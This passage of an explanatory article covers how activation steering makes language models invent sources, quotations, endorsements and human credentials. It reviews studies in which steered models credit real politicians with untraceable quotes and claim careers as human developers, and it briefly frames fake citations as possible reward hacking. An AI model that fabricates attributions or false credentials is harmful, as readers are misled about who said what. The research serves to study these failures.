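# Why activation steering makes language models invent experts, citations and institutional backing

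## Activation steering and the kinds of false attribution

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. While the model generates text, software adds a fixed vector to its activations, the intermediate values that its weights compute from the input. This shifts the output towards whatever the vector represents, such as a tone, a political side or a persona. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with the two older ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input.

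Steering often has unintended effects. One is false attribution, where a steered model supports its answer with claims it wrongly attributes to an expert, a study or an organisation. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, for example, Tam (2026) steered a model towards one US party or the other, and it produced quotations attributed to real politicians that Tam could not trace to anything they had said.

### How a transformer writes

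Nearly all current language models are transformers, which write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Braun (2025), breaks this process into five steps. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each an ID number, so that "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table turns each ID into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B Chat, the model Braun studied), and each layer adjusts it based on the surrounding tokens. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, such as "sleeps", and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

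The model does not look up who said what at any point in this loop. It produces a surname, a journal title and a page number the same way it produces "sleeps". Each token, once written, becomes input for the next. After the words "according to a study by the", the most likely continuation is the name of some institution, whether or not any institution did the study. So an edit that makes "according to" slightly more probable at one position can lead the model to name a source in the rest of the sentence.

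Steering intervenes in the residual stream, the running vector that each token position carries up through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. The layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes there stays until a later layer deletes it.

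This additive design makes steering easy. When software adds a vector after layer 13, layer 14 processes it exactly as it processes the output of the earlier layers, because it receives the two as a single sum. Experimenters usually pick a layer near the middle of the stack, because an edit near the bottom would come before the model has formed any abstract representation worth editing, and an edit at the very top would leave no later layers to work the change into the text.

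### Where a steering vector comes from

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model represents a concept such as sentiment or political ideology as a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more of the concept it represents. Braun calls the strong version, that all or nearly all features work this way, "almost certainly false" for transformers. Good evidence supports the weak version, that single directions approximate some features well enough to be useful. Researchers commonly use three methods to find these directions.

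The standard recipe is the difference of means. Braun's thesis has a clear example, for the trait of preferring small immediate rewards. The prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, as options A and B. The model processes the prompt twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, and the experimenter records the activation at that answer both times. Over N such pairs, the steering vector s is the average difference:

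s = (1/N) · Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

Here a(x⁺) is the activation for the example that shows the behaviour, and a(x⁻) is the activation for the example that does not. The subtraction cancels what the two examples in a pair share, such as topic and format, and the averaging reduces the effect of quirks in any one pair. Braun used 250 pairs per vector. Activation Addition, an early method, used a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate".

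The vector keeps every average difference between the two sets, including any the experimenter didn't intend to capture. Suppose someone subtracts the average activations for Democratic texts from those for Republican texts. Republican texts presumably name Republican politicians more often, so the vector will contain some tendency to name Republicans along with whatever it contains of Republican opinion, and the subtraction doesn't separate the two.

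A second way to find a steering direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off an activation. The probe multiplies the activation by a list of learned weights, adds up the result and compares it with a threshold. The weights form the direction that best separates the two classes, and an experimenter can steer with it. This direction can differ a good deal from the difference of means because the probe also takes account of how widely each class spreads. A good probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but only an intervention can show whether later layers use it. Some methods use probes only to choose where to intervene. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one that trains a probe on each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens), keeps the heads whose probes best separate true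 answers from false ones, and then shifts those heads' activations along an ordinary difference of means.

The third source of directions is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Tam's had 32,768 directions for activations of 4,096 numbers and could use at most 64 at a time. Researchers call these directions latents, and many have a meaning that people can recognise from the texts that activate them. Each latent has a natural range, the values it takes on ordinary, unedited input. Steering can add a single latent's direction or a combination of several. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares each latent's average activity on texts that show the target behaviour with its average on neutral texts, then builds a direction from a few latents that are selective for the behaviour.

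This is meant to produce a cleaner vector, with less of the "name a Republican" problem, but there is little evidence so far that it does. *Right Token, Right Time* presents the benefit as an expectation. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* compares methods and concludes that steering with sparse autoencoders is harder to evaluate and has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings.

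### Adding the vector and taking it out

The edit itself fits on one line:

h′ = h + α · n · v

Here h is the activation before the edit, h′ is the activation after it, v is the steering vector scaled to length one, n is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the steering strength. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* and make the edit at every token of the prompt and answer. The formula includes n because activations differ in length between layers and models, so adding a vector of length 3 can be a large change in one case and a small change in another.

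Suppose the typical activation length is 20, and an activation of that length is perpendicular to v. Unrelated directions are usually nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within three degrees of a right angle. With α = 0.15, the edit adds a vector of length 3. By Pythagoras, the new activation has length √(400 + 9), or about 20.2. It has turned by about 8.5 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 3/20. With α = 0.3, the added vector has length 6, the new length is about 20.9, and the turn is about 17 degrees.

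So the activation changes direction but barely grows. That matters because layers rescale their input to a standard size before working on it (layer normalisation), which cancels most of any change in length but keeps the change in direction. If the activation already points partly towards v, the same push turns it less and lengthens it more.

A steering strength α cannot simply be carried over from one paper to another, because models tolerate different strengths and papers define α differently. Ong and colleagues most often stopped at 0.02 on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and at 0.04 on the larger Gemma-3-12B, because stronger steering broke up the text. A strength of 0.02 turns an activation perpendicular to the steering vector by little more than one degree. The same researchers could use a range about ten times as wide on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Braun multiplies the raw difference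 of means by 1, whatever its length, and *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) gives α as an absolute length with no factor n.

Ablation is the opposite edit. Where steering puts more of a direction into the activation, ablation takes out whatever is already there:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

The dot product h · v measures how far the activation extends along v, and the formula subtracts that much. If an activation of length 20 has a component of 4 along v, ablation removes the 4, leaves a vector of length 19.6 and turns it by about 11.5 degrees. If the activation is perpendicular to v, ablation does nothing. The size of an ablation therefore depends on the activation, whereas the experimenter chooses the size of a steering edit. Steering with a negative α also differs from ablation because it can push the component along v past zero and make it negative.

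*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the usual version of the edit, which removes a difference-of-means direction at all token positions and in all layers. If the edit removes the direction in only one layer, later layers can add it back. Zero is also not necessarily neutral. If ordinary text has a component of 4 along some direction, setting that component to 0 also shifts the activation, possibly in an unusual way.

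### Five kinds of false attribution

An attribution is a statement that some person, publication or institution said, found or endorsed something. It is fabricated when the source does not exist, or when it exists but did not say, find or endorse what the text claims. These failures need different checks. The table sorts them into five kinds, with examples from an imaginary answer about rent control.

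| Kind | What the answer might contain | What a checker would find |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A study by a named economist | No such study, and perhaps no such economist |
| Real source, invented statement | A quotation from a sitting senator | A real senator who never said it |
| Real work, altered details | A well-known book on housing with the wrong subtitle | A real book that almost matches |
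| Claimed institutional endorsement | "The national architects' association backs the measure" | A real association that took no position, or took the opposite one |
| Self-claimed credentials | "In my twenty years as a city planner" | A language model, with no career |

Research on false citations in academic writing, which didn't involve steering, supports the first three. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated citations from papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Sixty-six had no overlap with any real work, and 27 mixed true and false details. One of the mixed ones cited a real paper on a reasoning test called MuSR but left out two of its authors, added someone who wasn't an author and named the wrong conference. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) has a similar ranking. At its last level, the paper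 exists and every bibliographic detail is right, but the paper does not support the claim. A database lookup won't catch this, so somebody has to read the paper.

Models freely mix real and invented details, so separating invented sources from altered ones requires a rule. Fabricated references often put real authors' names on fictitious titles, according to the earlier work that *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) adds real journals paired with papers they never printed, and titles that drift into near-paraphrases of real ones. A workable rule is to call a source altered if its details, on the whole, point to one real work, and invented if they don't. By this rule, a reference with a drifted title is altered, while a paper nobody wrote is invented even if it carries a real professor's name. Ansari files that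 last case under mixed details, so the 27 citations in that group include more than altered works.

Catalogues of bad citations have no category for the other two kinds, false endorsements and self-claimed credentials, because neither looks like a citation. An endorsement reports a position and usually quotes nothing, so a search for the exact words will not expose it. (If the answer credits the association with a particular sentence or finding, it belongs with the invented statements.) With self-claimed credentials, the model presents itself as the authority. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 3 32B away from its default assistant character, told it that it was a debugger and asked its name. It answered as a human software developer with "over a decade of experience". Part of this answer follows the prompt, which assigned the role, but the model added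 the human name and the decade of experience. Without steering, it gave its name as Qwen. Anthropic, the AI company where some of these researchers work, likewise describes steered models that invent human backstories and claim years of professional experience.

All five differ from plain factual error. "Rent control halved construction" may be false, but without a source it involves no false attribution. If an answer correctly cites a real report that makes this claim, the attribution is true even if the claim is false. A model can also attach an invented study to a correct claim, and a test that scores only the correctness of claims would mark the answer correct.

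A model can produce more false citations just by citing more often. If it names twice as many sources and the same share of them are false, it produces twice as many fabrications. Ong and colleagues measure 67 behaviours, including "citation explicitness", the habit of attaching named sources to factual claims. The score does not depend on whether the sources exist.

A false attribution has to be a definite statement that a reader could check, so incoherent text does not count. When steering is strong enough, a model's output breaks down into loops and fragments, and a name that appears among them attributes nothing to anyone. The two placeholder citations in Ansari's sample, one of which gives its author as "Firstname Lastname", also count as incoherent because they are formatted like references but name no source.

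### Three explanations

There are three possible explanations for why steering a model towards a political side or a persona also makes it invent authorities. For each, one observation is especially worth looking for.

According to the first explanation, steering disrupts the model's processing. A strong enough push takes activations off-manifold, outside the region they occupy on ordinary text, so later layers have to process values that, as Braun puts it, "they were never trained on". The model might then fail to recall who said what while still producing grammatical text. The strongest evidence for this explanation would be a random-direction control, a run with a random vector of the same length, that produced about as many fabricated attributions as the real steering vector.

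The second explanation is entanglement, where moving one feature also moves others. Two directions are entangled when they are not perpendicular. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.4, a push of 3 along one moves the activation 1.2 along the other. A partisan vector might therefore also push the model towards quoting authorities or sounding certain, though nobody intended it to. The strongest evidence for this explanation would be a run in which removing the suspect component from the steering vector stops the inventions but preserves the change of stance. *Abstention is not Refusal* applies this kind of removal to two other directions, one for refusing a request and one for admitting ignorance.

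The third explanation is that the model learns the habit in training. People who argue for a side cite that side's authorities, so a model trained on their writing learns the stance and the sourcing together, and later training may reinforce the habit. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that this later training rewards answers that look well supported, and that a rater who never looks up the reference will score a fake one as highly as a genuine one. Steering would then only select which side the model argues. A prompted-stance control supports this explanation, because an unsteered model asked to argue the same position invented sources at the same rate.

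These explanations can all be partly true, even of a single sentence. A steering vector might make the model slightly more likely to cite someone, patterns learned from partisan writing might determine whom it cites, and the disturbance to its activations might impair its recall of what that person said. The most obvious experiment, increasing the steering strength and checking whether fabrications rise, is therefore less informative than it looks because, as Braun notes, a larger push raises both the risk of leaving the activation manifold and the risk of moving entangled features.

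## What steered models have been observed to invent

There are few published examples of steered models inventing sources, and most come from *The Amplifying Mirror*. In it, Tam investigated where a model represents party identity and whether editing that representation changes the text. The outputs, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model that Meta last updated in 2024, included invented quotations.

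The steering direction came from 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. Tam ran every tweet through the model, recorded the activations in each of its 32 layers, and trained a probe at each layer to predict the author's party from them. The usual score for such a probe is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. The AUC started near 0.5, the level of guessing, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and stayed above it. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right 64.4% of the time, so its activations hold much more information about party than its answers do.

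Tam steered at layer 18, where the direction had settled, and used the probe's weights because the probe's AUC there was 0.935 on tweets it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.715 for an ordinary difference of means. Tam acknowledges that this direction is whatever separates the two parties' tweets, which may include more than their opinions.

The main experiment used 150 prompts on contested issues. The prompts printed in the paper are unfinished sentences such as "Medicare for All would". Tam edited the activations by ablating the party direction, pushing them towards its Democratic end, or pushing them towards its Republican end. The strengths ranged from 0.15 to 0.3.

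### How strong was the steering?

Tam describes the steering strength, α, in two inconsistent ways. One passage scales α to the activation's existing component along the party direction, while another equates strengths of 0.15 to 0.3 with 15–30% of the activation's whole length.

The difference is large because ordinary activations have only a small component along this direction. Tam (2026), in a companion paper, *The Neutral Mask*, ran 84 prompts through the same model without steering and measured this component, the partisan score, at layer 18. The scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, with a mean of 0.169. Thirty per cent of that mean is only about 0.05, less than a third of the gap between the average Republican tweet and the average Democratic one. With a negative α, a 30 per cent change could only shrink a Republican-leaning score, not turn it Democratic.

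The percentage probably refers to total length, because the outputs look like the result of a bigger push. If so, even the weakest push went far outside the natural range. In *The Neutral Mask*, a vector of length 3 along the party direction moved the score by 6, so a push must be shorter than about 0.2 to move it by no more than 0.4, the width of the natural range. A 15% push is that short only if the activation itself is shorter than about 1.3. If activations were that small, it would be hard to explain why the same model still wrote ordinary prose after Tam added vectors of length 6 along other directions.

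### Three patterns in the outputs

Tam calls the first pattern stance inversion. When steered left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective", but when steered right, it called it "a nightmare for taxpayers".

In a register shift, the position stays the same but the style of argument changes. Steering left and steering right both produced text against repealing Obamacare, but the leftward version quoted a Democratic politician and the rightward version listed health organisations. The category is slightly generous, because someone who expected rightward steering to produce support for repeal would call this output a failure.

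Tam worried most about named-entity fabrication, where the model names a particular politician, organisation or news outlet and often supplies a quotation. The table lists the sources in the five political examples Tam prints.

| Prompt | Strength | Ablation | Steered left | Steered right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | 0.15 | None | None | Rep. Mo Brooks, quoted |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | 0.2 | None | Study by the Economic Policy Institute | Study by the Cato Institute |
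| Repealing Obamacare would | 0.2 | Unnamed "public-health advocates" | Harry Reid, quoted | Three health organisations |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | 0.2 | Byline of Jonathan Turley | Barack Obama, quoted | None |
| Bernie Sanders represents | 0.3 | None | None | Byline of Michael Barone |

Named sources appear in four of the five rightward outputs, three of the five leftward ones and one of the five ablations. The difference is suggestive, but Tam chose these prompts for display, and five outputs of each kind is a small sample.

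### Checking the attributions

Tam's failure to trace the quotations is good evidence that the model invented them when the speaker is a former president, because reporters write down a former president's public remarks. It is weaker evidence that the model invented "reckless", the one word it credited to Harry Reid, the former Democratic leader in the Senate, in an unspecified CNN interview. Reid did oppose repeal, and it would be nearly impossible to prove that he never used the word.

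At least one attribution is sound. The model credited the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, with finding that a $15 minimum wage would raise earnings for about 41 million workers. The institute's *Raising the minimum wage to $15 by 2024 would lift wages* gives a headline figure of 41 million, combining 22.5 million workers who would get a direct raise with 19 million whose employers would adjust their pay as a result. Two years later, *Raising the federal minimum wage to $15 by 2024 would lift pay* (Cooper, 2019) lowered the estimate to nearly 40 million, so the model reproduced the older figure. Tam lists this output under stance inversion and doesn't call it invented, but anyone who counted every named source in a steered output as a fabrication would misclassify this one.

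The output on the other side credits the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, with a study that puts the cost at about $1,200 a year for the average family. Cato might publish such a study, but Tam doesn't say whether this one exists.

The claim about health organisations is also close to the truth. When steered right, the model wrote that the American Cancer Society, the American Diabetes Association and the American Heart Association all oppose repealing Obamacare. In 2017 the diabetes and heart associations and the Cancer Society's advocacy arm publicly opposed the Republican bills to repeal and replace the law. Opposing those bills is arguably not the same as opposing repeal in general, but the model didn't make up the organisations' opposition.

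The model gave Obama roughly the right position, but in words that can't be traced. It had him call court expansion a "grave threat" and "a mistake" at a virtual fundraiser for the Democratic National Committee. According to The Nation's *Barack Obama Is Wrong to Oppose Expanding the Supreme Court*, Obama did warn that adding seats would further erode faith in the Court, but on the podcast *Pod Save America*. The invented phrases are at least as close to what Joe Biden said. According to MPR News' *Biden campaign continues to deflect on court-packing* (2020), Biden called court packing "a terrible, terrible mistake" and warned that the Court would lose its credibility after repeated rounds of it. The model may have mixed up two Democrats, or it may have written what any Democrat who opposed the idea would be likely to say, and the output would look the same in both cases.

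Tam calls the Turley byline fabricated, but the model's article is close to real documents in date and argument. Jonathan Turley is a law professor whose publication list, GW Law's *Turley, Jonathan*, includes opinion pieces for The Hill, a Washington newspaper. The model dated its article seven o'clock on the morning of 20 September 2020, two days after the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg revived the argument about enlarging the Supreme Court. Two weeks later, in *Ginsburg's Nightmare*, a column for The Hill, Turley (2020) argued that packing the Court would destroy it. He had already made a similar case on 25 September (Turley, 2020), and he repeated it on Fox News on 12 October, as Creitz (2020) reports in *Packing the Supreme Court would 'do considerable violence to the institution'*. The model's line about undermining "the institution's integrity" would fit into any of these, but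 it is uncertain whether Turley published that article, in those words, at that time.

Mo Brooks is the clearest case of a real person given an invented statement. The model correctly identified the former congressman as a Republican from Alabama, but it attributed to him a prediction of a tax increase "likely in the range of 20–30%", for which Tam found no source. This happened at a strength of 0.15, the weakest Tam used. The example of Michael Barone, a real conservative columnist, is weaker because the model supplied little more than a byline and a sentence or two about Sanders.

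The altered book titles come from a separate group of five questions with no explicit political content. When the model was steered to the political right and asked what the American Dream means today, it wrote a blurb for an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour*, a conservative podcast. In the blurb, the guest was the historian Wilfred McClay and the book discussed was "Land of the Free: What Keeps Us Together in a Century of Division". McClay's actual book is *Land of Hope: An Invitation to the Great American Story*. Tam mentions the book in passing and doesn't remark on the title.

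When the model was steered left and asked about the biggest challenge facing young people, it cited the psychologist Jean Twenge and gave her book *iGen* the subtitle "Why Generation Z is Growing Up More Slowly Than Any Previous Generation". The book is real, but its subtitle starts with "Why Today's Super-Connected Kids Are Growing Up Less Rebellious". The invented subtitle is a fair paraphrase of one of the book's main arguments. The model seems to have reproduced the gist but not the wording, a common recall error in people and unsteered models too.

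One attribution in the printed examples is accurate, another is nearly accurate, and several attach untraceable words to people who held roughly the position in question.

### Do the sources match the sides?

Tam argues that these fabrications are "structured" rather than random. On this view, the model attributes plausible statements to real authorities from the camp it is steered towards, because the party direction also carries information about who speaks for which side.

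Some of the references suited the political direction of the steering well. Rightward steering led to mentions of Brooks, Cato, Barone and *The Federalist Radio Hour*. The Economic Policy Institute and Reid appeared under leftward steering, as did the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates in text about the American Dream.

Three of the ten amplified outputs in the political table take positions at odds with the steering. When steered right on court packing, the model condemned "a power grab by Trump", then argued that a law enlarging the Court to 13 justices would be constitutional. When steered left on the same issue, it produced a Democrat who opposed packing, although most supporters of enlarging the Court were Democrats. When steered right on Obamacare, it listed opponents of repeal. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam acknowledges that amplification sometimes reversed the expected direction.

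Tam also lists people named in the unprinted outputs. Those steered left credited statements to Anthony Fauci, Rochelle Walensky, Peter Hotez, Leana Wen and Senator Debbie Stabenow, and those steered right credited statements to Marc Siegel and Paul Offit. Siegel, a Fox News medical commentator, is an unsurprising choice for a right-leaning output. Offit is a surprising one because he is a vaccine scientist best known for arguing against the anti-vaccine movement.

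Even if the matching were perfect, it wouldn't show that the party direction stores who says what. Once the text contains "a nightmare for taxpayers, says Rep.", a Republican is the obvious continuation, whether or not steering produced those words. Steering might need to produce only the hostile opening, and ordinary next-token prediction would then produce the congressman's name. An experimenter could test this by writing the opening by hand, switching the steering off and seeing whom the model names.

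The examples count against the simplest disruption explanation, that steering destroys the model's recall entirely. A model with no recall would not correctly label Brooks "R-AL" or reproduce a think tank's headline figure. Steering could still damage recall partially, so that the model remembers a politician's party and state but not exact words.

### What would the model have written without steering?

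Tam's tables have no unsteered column, so they can't show whether steering caused any particular attribution. The ablations help a little, as do the unsteered outputs in *The Neutral Mask*.

The scores in *The Neutral Mask* suggest that activations have only a very small component along the party direction, so a model with that component ablated should write much as an unsteered one would. However, the scores come from the prompts alone, and the component could grow while the model writes. The Turley byline is the most awkward output in the study to explain because it appeared when Tam ablated the component, which suggests that the model could produce such inventions with hardly any interference.

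*The Neutral Mask* includes the unsteered model's response to "Medicare for All would", one of the prompts Tam used with steering in the other study. Tam prints the opening of the response, which describes the policy neutrally and cites nobody. The contrast with the Mo Brooks quotation looks like good evidence that steering caused the difference.

But the two outputs differ in form as well as politics. The unsteered model started a new sentence, as a chatbot would, with "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform". The ablated model finished the sentence it was given with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". A base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no training as an assistant, also finishes the sentence. Llama's base model completed the same stub with "be a disaster for the American people".

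The prompt format is a more likely cause of the difference than ablation, which is probably too small an edit to have turned a chatbot into a text-continuer. The outputs would differ in this way if Tam fed the stubs in as raw text in one study and as chat messages in the other. This is a guess, because Tam doesn't describe the format in either paper.

The wording of the prompt matters because the model continues the kind of document the prompt resembles. "Packing the Supreme Court would be a disaster for American democracy" is a headline. On a news site, a byline with a date and time follows the headline, and the model produced one. "Be a nightmare for taxpayers, says Rep. Mo Brooks (R-AL)" reads like the opening of a news story. Even the full questions seem to have worked as headlines. The model continued "What's the biggest challenge facing young people today?" with "5 experts weigh in"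 when Tam steered left and "It's not what you might think" when Tam steered right.

Documents like these name many sources, so a model that imitates them will name sources too, and it will get some wrong because it can't look them up. Given "The ACLU fights for", the unsteered base model went further and wrote as the American Civil Liberties Union itself, describing how "we work" to ensure dignity for prisoners.

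In *The Neutral Mask*, however, Tam also steered the Instruct model along five individual directions from a sparse autoencoder, with vectors up to length 6. The text remained balanced, and the printed samples name no authorities. So strong steering at layer 18 doesn't always make this model quote people. This is weak evidence that disruption isn't the full explanation, because the steering caused no visible problems in the text. But the printed samples are short, and none shows the effect of the full party direction at the same vector length.

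*The Amplifying Mirror* also gives no count of the fabrications. With 150 prompts and two directions of amplification, there must have been at least 300 amplified outputs. Tam prints ten of them and names seven more people the model attributed statements to in the rest, so the fabrication rate could be 5% or 50%. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so a single pair of outputs can also differ by chance, and the model might have cited someone else or no one in a second run.

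The Brooks quotation shows that this model, steered weakly to the right, can attribute a specific figure to a real congressman, and a reader can check each detail. The transcript doesn't show how often this happens or why. To find out, Tam would have needed to count attributions and compare the steered runs with unsteered runs, a random-direction control and a prompted-stance control.

### Claimed careers and birthplaces

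The best evidence on self-claimed credentials comes from *The Assistant Axis*. Lu and colleagues tested three models, compared steered runs with unsteered ones and sorted the answers into categories.

The researchers' steering direction runs between a model's default assistant character and the other characters it can play. To find it, they asked each model to play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and averaged its activations over the answers where it fully took on a role. They then subtracted this average from the model's activations as the default assistant. In the experiment, they pushed activations along this direction, away from the assistant.

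The test used 50 roles that are already close to the assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Unsteered models usually accept such a role while still identifying themselves as an AI, so it would be easy to see if steering stopped this. Each role was paired with four system prompts (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) and five questions about identity, such as "Who are you?", for a total of 1,000 combinations.

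Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each answer came from the assistant or from someone else. It divided the non-assistant answers into three groups:

- **Human:** the model gives itself a human name or mentions some lived experience.
- **Nonhuman:** it makes up a software-like name, such as "AccountBot".
- **Mystical:** it speaks in an esoteric way, which happened mostly under strong steering.

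All three models took on new characters more often as the steering grew stronger, but the kinds of characters differed. Llama 3.3 70B was the most likely to drop the assistant persona, and split evenly between human and nonhuman characters. Gemma 2 27B rarely claimed to be human and usually took nonhuman names. Qwen 3 32B most often claimed to be a person, with a birthplace or years of experience. Since the three models responded so differently to the same kind of edit, steering away from the assistant doesn't automatically produce invented careers.

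Qwen's printed answers changed with steering strength. Told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, the unsteered model said that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. With steering, it claimed to come from "the vibrant city of São Paulo". With more steering, its answer began with the year 1993 and moved on to how to be free. In the debugger role, Qwen first claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with a decade of experience, and then, with more steering, C-17, a coder who prays to the god of the code. The false career appeared at the middle stage, when the text was still coherent and a reader might believe it.

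However, the judge's categories don't measure credentials. The judge counts an answer as human whether it contains only "I'm Alex" or includes a claim of ten years in the trade. If the judge sorted the answers correctly, the share of human answers is therefore only an upper limit on how common claimed careers are.

There is also a good case that the answer "Alex Carter" doesn't reflect a gap in Qwen's knowledge, since Qwen answered the same question correctly without steering. The prompt set up a fiction in which Qwen was a human debugger, who would have a name and a work history, so the answer makes sense within that fiction. Steering may have changed how fully Qwen played the part.

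Work on ordinary role-play, with no steering to create the characters, supports this reading. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B as its usual assistant, as an assigned persona and as the author of a story. The personas were a janitor in a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. One latent that makes the model describe itself as artificial was active in 47% to 98.9% of the answers, depending on the persona. The model apparently still encoded that it was an AI while it spoke as a janitor or a dog.

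An additional state, which Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode, partly set the personas apart. One latent associated with it was active in 4.3% of ordinary assistant answers and in nearly all the answers from the janitor, the robot and the dog. When the researchers steered against this latent and a related one, the model went back to sounding like an assistant trying to portray a character. The latent was active in only 45% of answers from the English teacher, the most assistant-like of the four personas. This fits *The Assistant Axis*, where an unsteered model would play a lawyer or a debugger without fully becoming one. Steering away from the assistant may supply the missing immersion.

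That link is inferred from a much smaller model, and nobody has looked for the same latents in the steered Qwen. If the link holds, a claimed career and an invented quotation need different explanations, because the debugger was instructed to be someone else, while no instruction mentioned Mo Brooks. However, a prompt that reads like a headline may have been a tacit instruction to play the part of a news site.

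Advice from a made-up engineer with ten years of experience misleads a user whether or not the model was playing a role, but the distinction matters for designing a test. Asking a model to be a debugger and then asking its name almost invites it to make up a biography. A more telling test would give the steered model no role, ask it an ordinary technical question, and check whether it still claims ten years of experience.

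## Measured side effects of steering on accuracy and other behaviours

Researchers measure how often steering makes a model less accurate by giving steered and unsteered models the same tasks and comparing the scores. Printed transcripts can't show how often this happens. Several large studies have used this method to measure accuracy, sycophancy, political answers and how often the models named sources, but none counted invented sources.

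*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* is the broadest study. Ong and colleagues steered three small models towards one behaviour at a time and measured the effects on 66 other behaviours.

### How to measure one side effect

Ong and colleagues tested whether steering one behaviour also changes others, such as whether making a model more thorough also makes it disclose more uncertainty. For thoroughness, they built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and checked that steering with it changed thoroughness. Between 47 and 52 of their 67 vectors passed the equivalent check, depending on the model.

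Next they found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text stayed coherent and picked five evenly spaced strengths from it. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times. The prompts included vague requests, coding problems, questions about a document, complaints from upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

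For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for uncertainty disclosure, plotted against steering strength. The slope of that line is:

β = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

Here α is the strength used for an answer, ᾱ is the average strength, s is the answer's score, and the sums run over the 20 answers to that prompt. The average of the 96 slopes is one entry in Ong and colleagues' "cross-effect matrix", which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Multiplying an entry by the width of the strength range gives the total change in score.

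For example, suppose the score for uncertainty disclosure is 1.8 at a strength of −0.02, 2.0 at zero and 2.2 at 0.02. The slope is 10 points per unit of strength, so the score changes by 0.4 points across the 0.04-wide range. Negative strengths steer against thoroughness, so only half of that change, 0.2 points, comes from steering towards it.

### Side effects are common and often share a pattern

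Steering had a statistically significant side effect in 33% of the pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 49% on Gemma-3-12B and 50% on Qwen2.5-7B, so steering one behaviour typically changed between 22 and 33 others. Most of the changes were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering the model to explain its policies more clearly also made it offer more unsolicited suggestions.

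A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It runs from minimal, punchy answers to answers with more explanation, examples and suggestions. Steering towards one of the expansive behaviours therefore tends to increase the others.

A partisan vector that happens to make answers fuller could therefore produce more invented sources simply by giving the model more occasions to cite.

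Comparing answers of equal length wouldn't fully solve this problem. Length explained at most 19% of the variance in the side effects, and the pattern remained when Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length. A steered model could fit more examples and sources into the same number of words.

Elaboration isn't the whole story either. About half of the significant side effects stayed largely unchanged when the researchers removed the shared pattern.

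### Would the judge notice an invented source?

At least five of the 67 behaviours concern sourcing, grounding or uncertainty. The table lists what the judge scores for each and how an invented study would probably affect the score.

| Behaviour | What the judge scores | Likely effect of an invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Citation explicitness | Whether factual claims come with a named source, author, study or publication | Raises the score |
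| Source seeking | Whether the answer points to where its facts come from | Raises the score |
| Evidence boundedness | Whether claims stay within what the available evidence supports | Unclear, because the study looks like evidence |
| Uncertainty disclosure | Whether the answer admits doubt or gaps in knowledge | Little or none |
| Context faithfulness | Whether the answer keeps to a document supplied in the prompt | Lowers the score if the document doesn't mention the study |

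The judge receives only the user's request and the model's answer, so it can't look up references. None of the 67 behaviours measures whether factual claims are true.

Steering reliably changed all five of these behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, so an experimenter can make that model cite more without using a political vector. Knowing which other vectors increase citing as a side effect would be more useful, but the paper shows most of the matrix only as colour-coded charts, and none of the nine strongest side effects it lists for Gemma-3-4B involves any of these five behaviours.

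Even a complete set of numbers would be only indirect evidence about partisan steering, because none of the vectors represented a political side or a persona, and few of the prompts gave the model a reason to cite anyone (one was "Book me a flight"). The scores also need more checking against human judgement. One researcher rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the two sets of ratings met the team's standard for agreement on only four behaviours, none of which concerns sourcing.

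### What a random vector does

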